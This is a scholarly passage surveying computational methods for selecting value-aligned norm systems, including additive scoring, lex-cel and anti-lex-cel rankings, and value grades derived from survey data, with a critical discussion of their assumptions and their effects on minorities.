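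Values hardly change the structure of the problem. The designer can compute each norm's score in advance, so the solver gets a different number for each norm but no extra yes/no decisions or soundness constraints. To see whether the new numbers slowed the solver down, Serramia and colleagues took the hardest norm nets from their earlier tests, those without generalisation relations. They added one value for every 33 norms, a proportion they had found to be the hardest, and weighted representation, cost and values equally. The median times in seconds were:

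| Setting | 500 norms | 1,000 norms | 5,000 norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No values | 1.67 | 6.28 | 199.39 |
| Random links between norms and values | 1.67 | 6.82 | 227.27 |
| 20% of norms support the most preferred values, 80% the least | 1.67 | 6.37 | 190.91 |
| 80% support the most preferred values, 20% the least | 1.68 | 6.28 | 221.99 |

With 5,000 norms, random values raised the median time by about 14%, though the paper's text mentions increases of up to 20%. When most norms supported the least preferred values, the solver was slightly faster than with no values at all. According to the paper, clear differences in score let the solver discard weak norms early, whereas similar scores leave it with more combinations to compare. In a further test, large norm nets took less time when norms differed more in how many values they supported, which fits this explanation.

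All the support rates in these experiments were 1, so the timings do not cover norms that demote values. Including such norms would probably not make the problem much harder, because norms with negative scores are easy to discard, at least when values carry most of the weight.

### Are the numbers arbitrary?

The main objection to the additive method is that it requires numbers the designer doesn't have. In their 2020 paper, Serramia and colleagues object that the designer has to make up support rates, which invites errors and bias, and that the formula for the weights is "ad-hoc". An ordering establishes that free movement matters more than safety, but not how much more, so weights of 2 and 1 fit it as well as weights of 100 and 1. When only promotion counts at the airport, free crossing outscores the three safety norms combined if free movement weighs more than three times as much as safety,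 so the choice depends on a ratio that the society never stated.

One can reply that people often want to trade values off against each other, which requires numbers. A society that puts free movement first might still welcome a quick security check that prevents attacks. If free movement has weight 2 and safety has weight 1, a check that fully promotes safety and demotes free movement at −0.1 scores 0.8, so the method accepts it. An hour of questioning that also fully promotes safety but demotes free movement at −0.8 scores −0.6, so the method rejects it. A rule that always put free movement first would reject both, because both demote it.

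This is a good reason to use weights, but not these weights in particular. To capture the trade-offs people would accept, the designer would have to ask them how much of one value they would give up for another. Both formulas instead compute the weights from the ordering alone.

A designer who has only an ordering of the values can still test whether the result depends on the weights. Let safety have weight 1 and free movement any weight a greater than 1. With full demotion, free crossing scores a − 1, which is always positive, and each safety norm scores 1 − a, which is always negative, so free crossing wins whatever a is. When only promotion counts, the winner changes at a = 3. The designer then needs either better information about the trade-off or a rule that doesn't use weights, such as a lexicographic one.

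## Ranking norm sets so that the most preferred values come first

A designer who knows only the order of the values can avoid weighing them against each other by comparing norm systems on their best norms first. Serramia and colleagues proposed this method in 2020 to replace their additive score, and in 2021 they revised and extended it to problems other than norm selection.

Besides the norm net, the method needs a complete ranking of the values, which may contain ties, and a list of which norms promote which values. The list only records yes or no, so it has no degrees of support and no demotion. The method then takes three steps:

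1. Rank the norms by the values they promote.
2. Turn the ranking of norms into a ranking of all norm systems.
3. Take the highest-ranked norm system that is sound.

### From values to norms

The first step uses lex-cel, short for "lexicographic excellence", which Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti introduced in 2019 in social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences. In the 2021 version of the method, the designer sorts the values into classes of equally preferred values, Ψ₁, Ψ₂ and so on, with the most preferred class first. She then counts how many values in each class a norm promotes. The counts make up the norm's profile vector:

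μ(n) = (number of values in Ψ₁ that n promotes, number in Ψ₂, …)

Lex-cel orders profile vectors the way a dictionary orders words, so the first position where two vectors differ determines which norm ranks higher. In an example by Serramia and colleagues, one value ranks above two others that are tied, and the norms, here called a to d, are ranked as follows.

| Norm | Values it promotes | Profile vector | Place |
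|---|---|---|---|
| a | All three | (1, 2) | 1st |
| b | The top value | (1, 0) | 2nd |
| c | One of the tied values | (0, 1) | 3rd, tied |
| d | The other tied value | (0, 1) | 3rd, tied |

The 2020 version ranked norms less directly, using a method that can go wrong. Lex-cel was originally a way to rank individuals using only information about how well groups of them do. It counts how often each individual appears in the best groups, then in the next best, and so on. To apply this to norms, Serramia and colleagues replaced each value with the group of all norms that promote it, and ranked the groups as the society ranks the values.

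This method fails when two values have the same group of norms and a third value ranks between them. Suppose a town ranks safety first, comfort second and thrift third. A norm requiring smoke alarms is the only norm that promotes safety, and also the only one that promotes thrift, because fires are expensive. Two norms against noise promote comfort. The smoke alarm norm must rank at least as high as the noise norms, because safety is above comfort, and no higher than them, because comfort is above thrift. So all three norms tie. If the town can afford either the smoke alarm norm or both noise norms, the method picks the noise norms, because two norms outweigh one of the same rank, even though the town ranks safety above comfort.

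The 2021 version fixes this by counting values directly. The smoke alarm norm has the profile vector (1, 0, 1) and each noise norm has (0, 1, 0), so the smoke alarm norm ranks higher and is selected.

The repair makes the result depend more on how the designer lists the values. Suppose a society values safety and privacy equally and has one norm for each, so the norms tie. If the designer adds "security" as a third equally preferred value, and the safety norm also promotes it, the safety norm's count rises to 2. That norm then outranks the privacy norm and, by the rule for norm systems explained below, any number of norms that promote only privacy. In the 2020 version, safety and security would have counted once because they would have had the same group of norms.

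The 2020 version also required that two exclusive norms never promote the same value. That would rule out a choice between driving on the left and driving on the right, since both rules promote safety. The 2021 definition drops the requirement.

### From norms to norm systems

Choosing norms resembles choosing students for scholarships or players for a team, because in each case somebody has to pick a set while knowing only which features matter most. Serramia and colleagues call this the dominant set selection problem. Its inputs are a set of elements, a ranking of their features, a list of the features each element has, and a test that accepts or rejects whole sets. The task is to find a set that passes the test and that no other passing set dominates. In norm selection, the elements are norms, the features are values, and the test is soundness.

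To see whether one set dominates another, we order the members of each from best to worst and compare them position by position, starting with the best. At the first position where the members differ in rank, the set with the better member dominates. If one set runs out of members before any difference appears, the longer set dominates.

The rule that ranks sets this way is called anti-lex-cel because it runs in the opposite direction to lex-cel. Let Ξ₁ be the class of the best norms, Ξ₂ the next class, and so on. Anti-lex-cel counts a norm system's norms in each class and compares two systems class by class, starting with Ξ₁. The system with more norms in the first class where the counts differ ranks higher. In the example with four norms, {a, b} has the counts (1, 1, 0) and {b, c, d} has (0, 1, 2), so {a, b} ranks higher.

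Serramia and colleagues justify the rule with four axioms:

- **Simple dominance.** If one norm ranks above another, then enacting only the first is better than enacting only the second.
- **Neutrality.** Only a norm's place in the ranking matters, so renaming the norms changes nothing.
- **Size monotonicity.** If one norm system is at least as good as another, adding norms to it makes it strictly better than the other.
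- **Independence of the worst elements.** If one norm system is strictly better than another, it stays better when the other gains norms that rank below everything in the first.

Anti-lex-cel is provably the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. To see how the axioms determine a ranking, suppose a₁ and a₂ are equally good, b is worse and c is worst, and compare {a₁, a₂, c} with {a₁, b}. By size monotonicity, {a₁, a₂} beats {a₁}. Since b ranks below both a₁ and a₂, independence of the worst elements implies that {a₁, a₂} also beats {a₁, b}. Adding c to {a₁, a₂} makes it better still, so {a₁, a₂, c} beats {a₁, b}.

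The published proof takes the last two steps in the wrong order. It adds c to the winner first, and then the axiom about worst elements no longer applies, because b doesn't rank below c. Swapping the two steps repairs the proof, so the theorem still holds.

The 2020 paper had only two axioms, and a ranking in which all norm systems tie would have satisfied both. The four axioms of 2021 are strong enough that anyone who rejects a result of anti-lex-cel must reject at least one of them. Simple dominance and neutrality are hard to dispute. Without size monotonicity, a rule could rank systems by their best norm alone. Without independence of the worst elements, it could rank larger systems first regardless of what they contain.

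### Turning the ranking into weights

Ranking every norm system explicitly is hopeless for long lists, since 100 norms already have more than 10³⁰ subsets. Serramia and colleagues therefore give each norm a weight, so that a solver can find the best sound norm system without building the ranking. Norms in the lowest class have weight 1. The weight of any other class is 1 more than the combined weight of all norms in lower classes:

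w(Ξᵢ) = 1 + Σ |Ξⱼ| · w(Ξⱼ), over all classes Ξⱼ below Ξᵢ

Here |Ξⱼ| is the number of norms in the class. Moving up by one class, from Ξᵢ₊₁ to Ξᵢ, adds |Ξᵢ₊₁| · w(Ξᵢ₊₁) to the sum, so each weight is the one below it multiplied by |Ξᵢ₊₁| + 1. This gives a simple closed form:

w(Ξᵢ) = the product of (|Ξⱼ| + 1) over all classes Ξⱼ below Ξᵢ

The solver maximises the total weight of the enacted norms, subject to the usual soundness constraints. The program is still additive, but each norm outweighs all the norms in lower classes combined, so lower norms cannot compensate for the loss of a higher one. The totals therefore rank norm systems exactly as anti-lex-cel does. If every class contains one norm, the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, as on the doubling scale for values, which did not depend on the number of norms.

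At the airport with seven candidate norms, suppose free movement ranks above safety. Free crossing has the profile vector (1, 0) and the six safety norms have (0, 1). The lower class has six members, so free crossing gets a weight of 7, and the solver maximises

7x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ + x₇

Free crossing scores 7 and the best sound combination of safety norms scores 3, so free crossing ranks higher. The additive score with promotion only had favoured the three safety norms. A weight of 4 would have been enough, because no sound norm system contains more than three safety norms.

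A longer example shows how the classes build up. A school awards three scholarships to eight students. It ranks academic excellence first, good behaviour and helping the staff equal second, and punctuality last. The students fall into six classes:

| Students | Profile vector | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| s₂ | (1, 2, 1) | 72 |
| s₁ | (1, 2, 0) | 36 |
| s₄, s₇ | (1, 1, 1) | 12 each |
| s₃, s₅ | (0, 2, 1) | 4 each |
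| s₈ | (0, 2, 0) | 2 |
| s₆ | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |

The top student's weight is 72, more than the other seven students' combined weight of 71. The school also wants at least one winner from each of two groups, s₁ to s₄ and s₅ to s₈. The solver picks s₁, s₂ and s₇, whose weights total 120. Without the quota, s₄ and s₇ would have tied for the third scholarship.

### When the weights become too large

Each weight is a product over all lower classes, so the weights grow very quickly. Computers usually store them in double precision, which represents every whole number exactly only up to 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. If 54 norms are each in a class of their own, the best one has a weight of 2⁵³. Adding the worst norm to it should raise the total by 1, but 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. The norm system with both norms then gets the same score as the one with only the best norm, although it is better.

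Even a few values can produce very large weights. Six values ranked without ties allow 63 different profile vectors, so there can be 63 classes of norms and a top weight of at least 2⁶². Larger classes increase the weights further. If 1,400 norms, about as many as the French consultations produced, are spread evenly over 20 classes, the top weight is 71¹⁹, or about 10³⁵.

Solvers can return a suboptimal norm set well before that point, because they normally stop once they are within a set margin of the optimum. CPLEX's default margin is 0.01% of the total, so it may leave out a useful norm whose weight is smaller than that.

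Solving class by class avoids large weights altogether:

1. Find the largest number of norms from the top class that a sound norm system can contain.
2. Require exactly that number, and maximise the number of norms from the second class.
3. Continue in the same way down to the lowest class.

This selects the same norm systems as anti-lex-cel because it fixes the counts in the order that anti-lex-cel compares them. Each norm counts as 1 or 0 in every run, so no total exceeds the number of norms. The solver must run once for each class, though every run leaves fewer norm systems for the next. In the airport example, the first run selects free crossing, and the second cannot add any safety norm to it.

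### Six tied answers at the border

If the society ranks safety above free movement, the six safety norms each have a weight of 2 and free crossing has a weight of 1. Serramia and colleagues report two optimal norm systems, both containing the security check and the customs form for everyone. One also has an ID requirement, and the other has a passport requirement.

Under the paper's own definitions, the six norm systems that tied when the regulator counted norms also tie here, each with a score of 6. A form for foreigners again scores the same as a form for everyone, because a yes/no link can't represent the fact that the form for foreigners covers fewer people.

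Inclusion power would break the tie in favour of the two printed answers. But the designer would first need to know about the tie, and a solver normally returns only one optimal solution unless she asks for all of them.

The same six norm systems win if the society values free movement and safety equally. All seven norms then have a weight of 1, so the method counts norms, and free crossing loses by 3 to 1. Whenever values are tied, the method therefore shares the additive score's bias towards values that many norms support.

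The border example in the 2021 paper does not show this bias, because it has two norms for each value. Free crossing and a ban on baggage scans promote free movement, while a passport requirement and compulsory baggage scans promote safety. Free crossing excludes the passport requirement, and the two norms on scans exclude each other. When the values are tied, four norm systems tie: one fully open, one fully closed and two mixed. The society's values are the same in both examples, which differ only in their candidate norms.

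### Are more norms always better?

Size monotonicity assumes that every candidate norm does some good and that this good always justifies having another rule. Serramia and colleagues (2020) state the first assumption explicitly. A designer can set a budget, but the method still uses as much of it as it can, even if the last norm added achieves almost nothing.

Much of the work on social laws instead treats fewer prohibitions as better because they leave people freer. Leximax, an older rule for ranking sets, also compares members from best to worst, but it ranks the smaller set higher if one set runs out before a difference appears. The ranking of the values doesn't determine whether a larger or smaller set is better. A society that cares about freedom from regulation could include it among its values, but this method can't count a norm against a value, so a norm set wouldn't rank lower for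 restricting people's freedom.

### Can many good norms outweigh one excellent norm?

Independence of the worst elements is more controversial, because it stops any number of lower-ranked norms from outweighing a higher-ranked one. The town needs this when choosing between smoke alarms and several norms against noise. But suppose it must choose between a norm requiring reflective house numbers, which occasionally help an ambulance find an address, and three noise norms that let the whole town sleep. Because safety ranks highest, the house-number norm wins if it promotes safety at all, however much good the noise norms do. The additive score had the opposite problem, since it let several mediocre norms for a lesser value displace one good norm.

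The method doesn't even consistently put the most preferred value first. Suppose the town ranks safety above comfort and can afford one of two packages:

- A lower speed limit, which promotes both safety and comfort.
- Norms requiring smoke alarms, stair rails and street lights, each of which promotes only safety.

The speed limit has the profile vector (1, 1) and the other three norms have (1, 0). The speed limit therefore forms a separate, higher class, and the method selects it because its weight of 4 exceeds their combined weight of 3. The town gets one safety norm instead of three because that norm also makes life more comfortable. A lesser value has outweighed additional support for a greater one, which a lexicographic method was meant to prevent.

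This happens because anti-lex-cel uses only the ranking of the norms, which no longer includes the values. A designer who wants the first value to take priority could instead count how often the whole norm system promotes each class of values. The second package would then rank higher, with counts of (3, 0) against (1, 1). Solving class by class works for this comparison too.

On a public participation portal, ranking norms by their combinations of values would also reward bundling. A resident who adds a popular comfort measure to a safety proposal would move that proposal above every proposal that is only about safety, however many there are.

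Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that many decision methods allow compensation, and they argue that the suitability of their own method is "strongly dependent on the context". They recommend it when the main concern is the excellence of individual elements, as in awarding prizes, scholarships or college places. They also mention avoiding incompetence as another possible aim, and list methods that allow compensation as future work.

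This is a fair defence of the rule for scholarships, where a student's merit does not depend on who else wins. It is less convincing for norms, because people live under all of them at once and care about their combined effect. Serramia and colleagues concede that the method also cannot represent features of a whole set, such as gender balance on a committee. The rule is most defensible for norms when the society treats its first value as close to absolute and every norm linked to that value makes a real difference to it.

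### Degrees of support and harm

Norms can promote values to different degrees and can also demote them. Lex-cel cannot handle either, so Serramia Amoros developed a second qualitative method in his thesis. Its ranking rule, multi-criteria lex-cel, also appears in Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023), *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making*.

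Instead of a number, the designer gives each pair of a norm and a value a label, such as "strongly promotes", "mildly promotes", "neutral", "mildly demotes" or "strongly demotes". There can be any number of degrees, but every positive label needs a negative counterpart of the same strength. For each class of equally preferred values and each strength, the method then computes a net alignment:

net alignment = number of values the norm promotes at that strength − number it demotes at that strength

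The norm's profile lists these numbers from the most preferred class to the least, and within each class from the strongest label to the weakest. The method again compares profiles like words in a dictionary. With a single strength and no demotion, this gives the same ranking as the 2021 version of lex-cel.

In this example, free movement ranks above safety at a border. The first number in each pair in the table is the net alignment for strong labels, and the second is the net alignment for mild labels.

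| Norm | Free movement | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Free crossing | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Faster passport gates | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| A norm that affects neither value | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Quick security check | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| An hour of questioning | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The norms are listed from best to worst. The method now distinguishes a quick check from an hour of questioning, which a yes/no link could not do. But both rank below a norm that does nothing, because even a mild demotion of the first value outweighs the strongest promotion of the second. In a worked example from the 2023 paper, an option that does very badly on the first criterion and very well on another ranks last, below an option that does no good on any criterion and harms two of the less important ones.

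Mild effects cannot outweigh a strong one within a class of equally ranked values either, however many there are. With six tied values, a norm that strongly promotes one and mildly demotes the other five has the profile (1, −5), and it ranks above a norm that mildly promotes all six, whose profile is (0, 6). Serramia and colleagues intend this, since they want to prevent trade-offs between labels of different strengths. But promotions and demotions of the same strength cancel out, so a norm that strongly promotes one value and strongly demotes another of equal rank has the same profile as a norm that affects neither.

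Serramia Amoros selects a norm system by combining the new ranking of norms with anti-lex-cel. This is a problem when norms can do harm, because anti-lex-cel uses only the order of the norms, and size monotonicity makes every additional norm an improvement. A norm that strongly demotes every value would rank last, but adding it to a sound norm system would still count as an improvement if the result remained sound. The designer can prevent this by first removing every candidate that ranks below a norm with no effect. In the border example, that would remove both the quick check and the hour of questioning.

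Labels are easier to supply than support rates because the designer doesn't have to choose between, say, 0.7 and 0.8. She must still use them consistently, so that "strongly promotes" means as much for safety as for free movement when the two values are equally preferred. She also has to decide where mild ends and strong begins, and a norm whose label changes from mild to strong can move ahead of any number of others.

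## Deriving a norm's support for a value from judgements of actions

The additive and lexicographic methods both rely on the designer to say which norms promote which values, but they don't stop her from contradicting herself. For example, she could rate both a permission to throw garbage aside and a prohibition on doing so as good for timeliness. In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) have the designer judge actions instead of norms, then use a formula to calculate from those judgements how much each norm supports each value. Serramia Amoros had proposed the approach in his thesis, and the 2023 article grounds it in ethics and tries it on survey data.

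### Two grades for every action

In this method, a value v is a pair of functions that grade actions from −1 to 1. From the standpoint of v, α⁺(a) measures how praiseworthy it is to perform action a, and α⁻(a) measures how praiseworthy it is not to perform it. Negative grades mean blame. An action includes its circumstances, so picking up garbage that blocks the way and picking up all garbage in sight are different actions, each with its own grades.

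The method uses two grades, one for performing an action and one for skipping it, because neither can always be inferred from the other. Donating a kidney to a stranger is highly praiseworthy, but few people would blame someone for not doing it. Philosophers call such actions, which go beyond duty, supererogatory. Returning a borrowed book earns little praise, but keeping it earns blame.

The grades must satisfy one condition:

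α⁺(a) · α⁻(a) ≤ 0

For a single value, then, performing an action and skipping it cannot both be praiseworthy or both be blameworthy. This excludes some real dilemmas. If someone has promised to visit two friends on the same evening, visiting the first breaks one promise and not visiting her breaks the other. In terms of keeping promises, both choices deserve some blame, but the method cannot record that.

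### From actions to norms

A promotion function turns the two grades into a norm's support for the value, again from −1 to 1. Serramia and colleagues require it to depend only on those grades and on whether the norm obliges, permits or prohibits the action. It must also have four properties:

- **Deontic coherence.** ("Deontic" means concerning duty and permission.) Obliging and permitting the same action never have opposite effects on a value. Prohibiting it never has the same effect as obliging or permitting it.
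- **Neutrality.** If both grades are 0, every norm on the action has a support of 0.
- **Praiseworthiness pursuit.** If performing the action is praiseworthy, obliging or permitting it must not demote the value, and prohibiting it must not promote the value.
- **Blameworthiness avoidance.** If performing the action is blameworthy, the signs reverse, and obliging the action must be at least as bad as permitting it.

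These properties rule out contradictory ratings like the ones for timeliness above, but they leave the size of the support open. Even a function that gives every norm a support of 0 satisfies them all. Serramia and colleagues choose a linear function:

| Type of norm | Support for the value |
|---|---|
| Obligation | (α⁺ − α⁻) / 2 |
| Permission | f · (α⁺ − α⁻) / 2 |
| Prohibition | (α⁻ − α⁺) / 2 |

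The designer sets the fraction f between 0 and 1. At 0, permissions don't count for or against any value, while at 1, permitting an action has the same support as obliging it. A low f therefore favours obligations to do good things, but it also makes permissions to do bad things look less harmful.

The rest of the procedure is the same additive method as before, except that these numbers replace the support rates the designer assigned by hand.

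### Scoring the garbage example

The 2023 version of the garbage example keeps the permission to throw aside garbage that blocks the way and the obligation to take it to the bin. Its third norm obliges people to take all the garbage they see to the bin. Civility ranks above timeliness, so their weights are 2 and 1. The fraction f is 1. The first grade in each pair in the table is for performing the action.

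| Norm | Civility grades | Timeliness grades | Support for civility | Support for timeliness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblige: bin garbage in the way | 0.8, 0 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Oblige: bin all garbage in sight | 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Permit: throw garbage aside | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

For the narrower obligation, support for civility is (0.8 − 0)/2 = 0.4 and support for timeliness is (−0.5 − 0.5)/2 = −0.5, so its score is (2 × 0.4) + (1 × −0.5) = 0.3. The permission excludes both obligations, and the wider obligation makes the narrower one redundant. A sound norm system can therefore contain at most one of the three, and the method selects the obligation to bin garbage that is in the way. If timeliness ranked first, the method would select the permission, with a score of 1.

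Even when civility ranks above timeliness, the best choice depends on how much more weight it has. If timeliness keeps a weight of 1 and civility has a weight of w > 1, the narrower obligation scores 0.4w − 0.5 and the wider one scores 0.5w − 1. The narrower obligation is the best choice when w is between 1.25 and 5, and the wider one is the best choice when w is above 5. When w is between 1 and 1.25, all three norms score below zero, so it is best to enact none of them.

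Whether timeliness belongs in the calculation is also debatable. Serramia and colleagues liken it to achievement, a value that psychologists associate with competence and personal success. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, argue that achievement is a matter of self-interest, not morality. They are criticising work on training individual agents, by a group of researchers that overlaps with Serramia's, but the objection applies here too. Without timeliness, the wider obligation scores 0.5 and the narrower one 0.4, so people have to clear up everything they see.

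In this example, the method requires twelve grades instead of six support rates, but the same grades can also be used to score norms that nobody has proposed yet. For instance, a prohibition on throwing garbage aside would score (2 × 1) + (1 × −1) = 1, more than any of the three candidates.

However, adding that prohibition to the list brings back the problem of overlapping norms. The solver would select both it and the narrower obligation, for a total of 1.3, unless the designer declared the pair redundant.

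### Duty, heroism and freedom

The linear formula uses only the difference between the two grades, so it discards the distinction the grades were introduced to capture. Suppose that, from the standpoint of helping others, running into a burning house to save a stranger has grades of 1 for performing and 0 for skipping. Phoning the fire brigade has grades of 0 and −1, because everyone expects it and failing to do it is shameful. The difference is 1 in both cases, so the formula gives each obligation a support of 0.5, although most people would make only the phone call compulsory.

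In the classical view that Serramia and colleagues summarise from the ethical literature, an obligation fits an action that is good to perform and bad to skip, while a permission requires only that the action be good to perform. But under the linear formula, if f is below 1, obliging a praiseworthy action always has more support than permitting it, even if nobody would be blamed for skipping it.

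Another formula could preserve the distinction and still have all the required properties. For praiseworthy actions, support for an obligation could equal the blame for not performing the action, and support for a permission could equal f times the praise for performing it. The method would then permit people to enter burning houses without obliging them to. The linear formula could still apply to all other cases.

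Freedom is harder to accommodate. Someone who values freedom may object both to a law that forces people to wear hats and to a law that forbids hats. But deontic coherence prevents an obligation and a prohibition on the same action from both demoting the same value. If the designer gives wearing a hat a positive grade for freedom, compulsory hats promote freedom. If she gives it a grade of 0, freedom has no bearing on either law. The objection is to the compulsion rather than the hat, and the promotion function has no input for compulsion. This follows from the required properties, so any other formula that satisfies them would have the same problem.

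Treating a permission as a discounted obligation causes a related difficulty. Sileno and Zurek mention that a permission can also be read as a protected liberty, which bans others from interfering. A permission for a couple to adopt would then oblige adoption agencies not to turn them away because of who they are. The permission's moral worth would depend largely on what agencies may do to couples, as well as on how good it is to adopt.

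Even the word "praiseworthy" is a doubtful choice for the grades. Knoks and Slavkovik separate judgements of good and bad, which come in degrees, from judgements of right and wrong, which do not, and place praise and blame in a further class. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) suggests measuring praise against what is standard or expected. By that measure, an action that does a lot of good may earn no praise because everyone does it. A designer who wants to know how much good a norm would do should therefore ask how good the actions are, rather than how praiseworthy.

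### Three countries in the European Values Study

Serramia and colleagues use the 2017 wave of the European Values Study to show how the inputs could come from data. The study has surveyed people in up to 47 European countries and regions every nine years since 1981. They imagine policymakers in Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic deciding whether to permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples, and whether to permit or prohibit divorce when it is justified. A norm set cannot both permit and prohibit the same action.

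The values are religion and permissiveness. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Weights.** The survey asks how important religion is in the respondent's life. Serramia and colleagues assume that people who call it important or very important rank religion above permissiveness, and that everyone else ranks permissiveness first. Each group's share of the respondents becomes the weight of its value. This replaces the weights that the method would otherwise compute from the ranking.
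2. **Grades.** The average answer of the religious group becomes religion's grade for an action, and the average answer of the non-religious group becomes permissiveness's grade. For adoption, the question is how far respondents agree that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. For divorce, it is how far divorce can be justified, from never to always. Linear formulas convert both scales to the range from −1 to 1.
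3. **Scores.** The survey does not ask about skipping either action, so the grade for skipping is set to the exact opposite of the grade for performing. With f = 1, a permission's support for a value then equals the grade for performing the action, and a prohibition's support is the same number with the sign reversed.

The inputs and results are as follows.

| | Sweden | Albania | Czech Republic |
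|---|---|---|---|
| Religion important | 371 people (31%) | 1,029 (72%) | 374 (22%) |
| Religion not important | 818 people (69%) | 400 (28%) | 1,361 (78%) |
| Adoption, religious group | 0.44 | −0.64 | −0.09 |
| Adoption, non-religious group | 0.61 | −0.58 | 0.12 |
| Divorce, religious group | 0.56 | −0.33 | 0.01 |
| Divorce, non-religious group | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| Score for permitting adoption | 0.56 | −0.62 | 0.07 |
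| Score for permitting divorce | 0.70 | −0.29 | 0.25 |
| Recommendation | Permit both | Prohibit both | Permit both |

For Czech adoption, the permission scores (0.22 × −0.09) + (0.78 × 0.12) = −0.020 + 0.094 = 0.074, which matches the printed 0.07. The prohibition scores −0.07, so the method recommends the permission.

Serramia and colleagues conclude that a ranking of values is not enough, because societies also interpret the same value differently. Sweden and the Czech Republic both rank permissiveness first, but religious Swedes view adoption by homosexual couples far more favourably than religious Czechs do.

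The case tests the weights only once, because the two groups take the same side in five of the six decisions. In Albania, for instance, both groups lean against adoption and divorce, so any positive weights lead to the same prohibitions. The exception is Czech adoption. If religion has a weight of r and permissiveness a weight of 1 − r, permitting adoption scores

−0.09r + 0.12(1 − r) = 0.12 − 0.21r

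This falls to zero at r = 0.12/0.21, or about 57%. Above that, the method recommends prohibiting adoption by homosexual couples, although neither group has changed its opinion. Since the printed grades are rounded, the true threshold could be from about 55% to 60%.

With weights computed from the ranking, the switch to prohibition would come earlier, as soon as religion ranked first. Religion would then have a weight of 2 against 1 for permissiveness, and permitting adoption would score (2 × −0.09) + 0.12 = −0.06. For a country with these grades and a religious majority of 52%, this method would therefore lead to a prohibition, while the other way of setting the weights would lead to a permission.

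### What the survey scores measure

With these inputs, the values have practically no effect on the scores. Multiplying each group's average answer by its share of the respondents and adding the results gives the average answer of all respondents, apart from small differences due to people who skipped a question. The designer could leave out the question about religion, average everyone's opinion of homosexual parents, and get practically the same scores. The Czech recommendation on adoption follows from an average of about 2.85, a slight lean towards agreement on the original scale, where 1 is strong agreement, 3 is neutral and 5 is strong disagreement.

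The grades are also a poor measure of the values they are named after. Nobody asked the respondents how much they care about permissiveness. Its grades are the opinions of people who don't consider religion important, so in Albania its grade for adoption by homosexual couples is −0.58, which indicates opposition. Serramia and colleagues take this as a sign that Albanians interpret permissiveness differently. A simpler explanation is that many non-religious Albanians are not permissive about such adoptions. The calculation also uses only two values, so it leaves out considerations that a legislator would probably start with, such as the welfare of children and equality before the law.

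The survey questions also aren't about the norms. Someone may doubt that homosexual couples are on average equally good parents and still want them to be allowed to adopt, because a child in an orphanage needs a home. Pollsters can ask about adoption directly. In VoxDash's *Gay and lesbian couples right to adopt children* (2022), 43% of 37,610 people in Czechia and many other countries agreed and 39% disagreed.

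The mismatch is worse for divorce. The candidate norms cover only justified divorces, whereas the survey asks how often divorce is justified. Albania's score of −0.29 corresponds to an average of about 4.2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A person who answers 4 thinks some divorces are justified, and presumably would not ban those. Yet the method recommends prohibiting justified divorces.

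The assumption about skipping also leads to odd results. If a Swedish couple has good grounds for divorce but stays married, their decision gets a grade of −0.76 under permissiveness, meaning that they are to blame for it. Permissive people would more likely say that the decision is up to the couple. Serramia and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that Europe's majority religions lay down precepts, but this reason does not apply to permissiveness. They add that setting all the grades for skipping to 0 would make little difference. This is correct, because it would halve every score without changing any signs.

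But skipping can be graded differently under the two values. If the grades stay opposite under religion while skipping is neutral under permissiveness, permissiveness's support for allowing adoption falls from 0.12 to 0.06. The Czech score drops to 0.03, and the method switches to prohibition once religion's weight passes 40%, rather than 57%.

The example also depends on which norms the list omits. With f = 1, obliging couples to divorce when they have grounds would score 0.70 in Sweden, the same as permitting them to, and with any smaller f the obligation would score higher than the permission. Serramia and colleagues leave out obligations because they do not seem reasonable candidates. This is sensible, but it means that they rule out compulsory divorce by their own judgement and not by the value scores.

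### A majority's opinion and a minority's rights

The recommendation on adoption affects homosexual couples and the children they might raise far more than anyone else, but the calculation gives a couple hoping to adopt no more weight than a respondent whom the law will never affect. If most people disapprove strongly enough, the method recommends a prohibition and classifies it as aligned with the society's values, whether or not the majority is entitled to decide the question.

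The method only identifies which norms fit the values it is given. A society can include equality or minority rights among those values, but this would not guarantee their protection. Equality would be one more term in the sum, and enough disapproval could outweigh it. If its grades came from a survey of the whole population, they would also reflect the majority's idea of equality. A designer who regards a right as non-negotiable should instead protect it with a constraint that forces the solver to include the permission whatever its score.

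*Encoding Ethics* presents the survey case as a proof of concept and leaves the choice of values and assumptions open to revision. Better survey questions would fix some of the problems, but not the way the sum treats minorities. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) still lists, among the field's unmet needs, a measure of how far norms promote or demote values. It also calls for group-level measures of misalignment that account for minority as well as majority values.

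Serramia and colleagues call their approach "inherently utilitarian". They warn that it may be impossible to quantify how good a norm is for a value, and that promoting and demoting values may not be all that matters when choosing norms. The label fits the method's compensatory sum. It fits less well in that utilitarians judge a rule by its consequences, whereas this method grades the regulated action without accounting for what happens once the norm is in force. A ban on divorce gets the same score whether couples stay together or separate without telling the authorities.

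They also acknowledge that the method is less useful where norms or values emerge without a designer, because it can then only measure how well the resulting norms fit the values. They assume that the designer knows the society's value system and describe finding it out as an open problem.

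## Finding out how a society ranks its values

All the selection methods so far take the society's ranking of its values as given. In 2023 Liscio and colleagues divided the work of finding it, which they call value inference, into three steps. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, summarise them as follows:

1. Value identification finds the values that matter in the context.
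2. Value system estimation finds how each person ranks those values.
3. Value system aggregation combines the individual results into one.

### Identifying the values and each person's ranking

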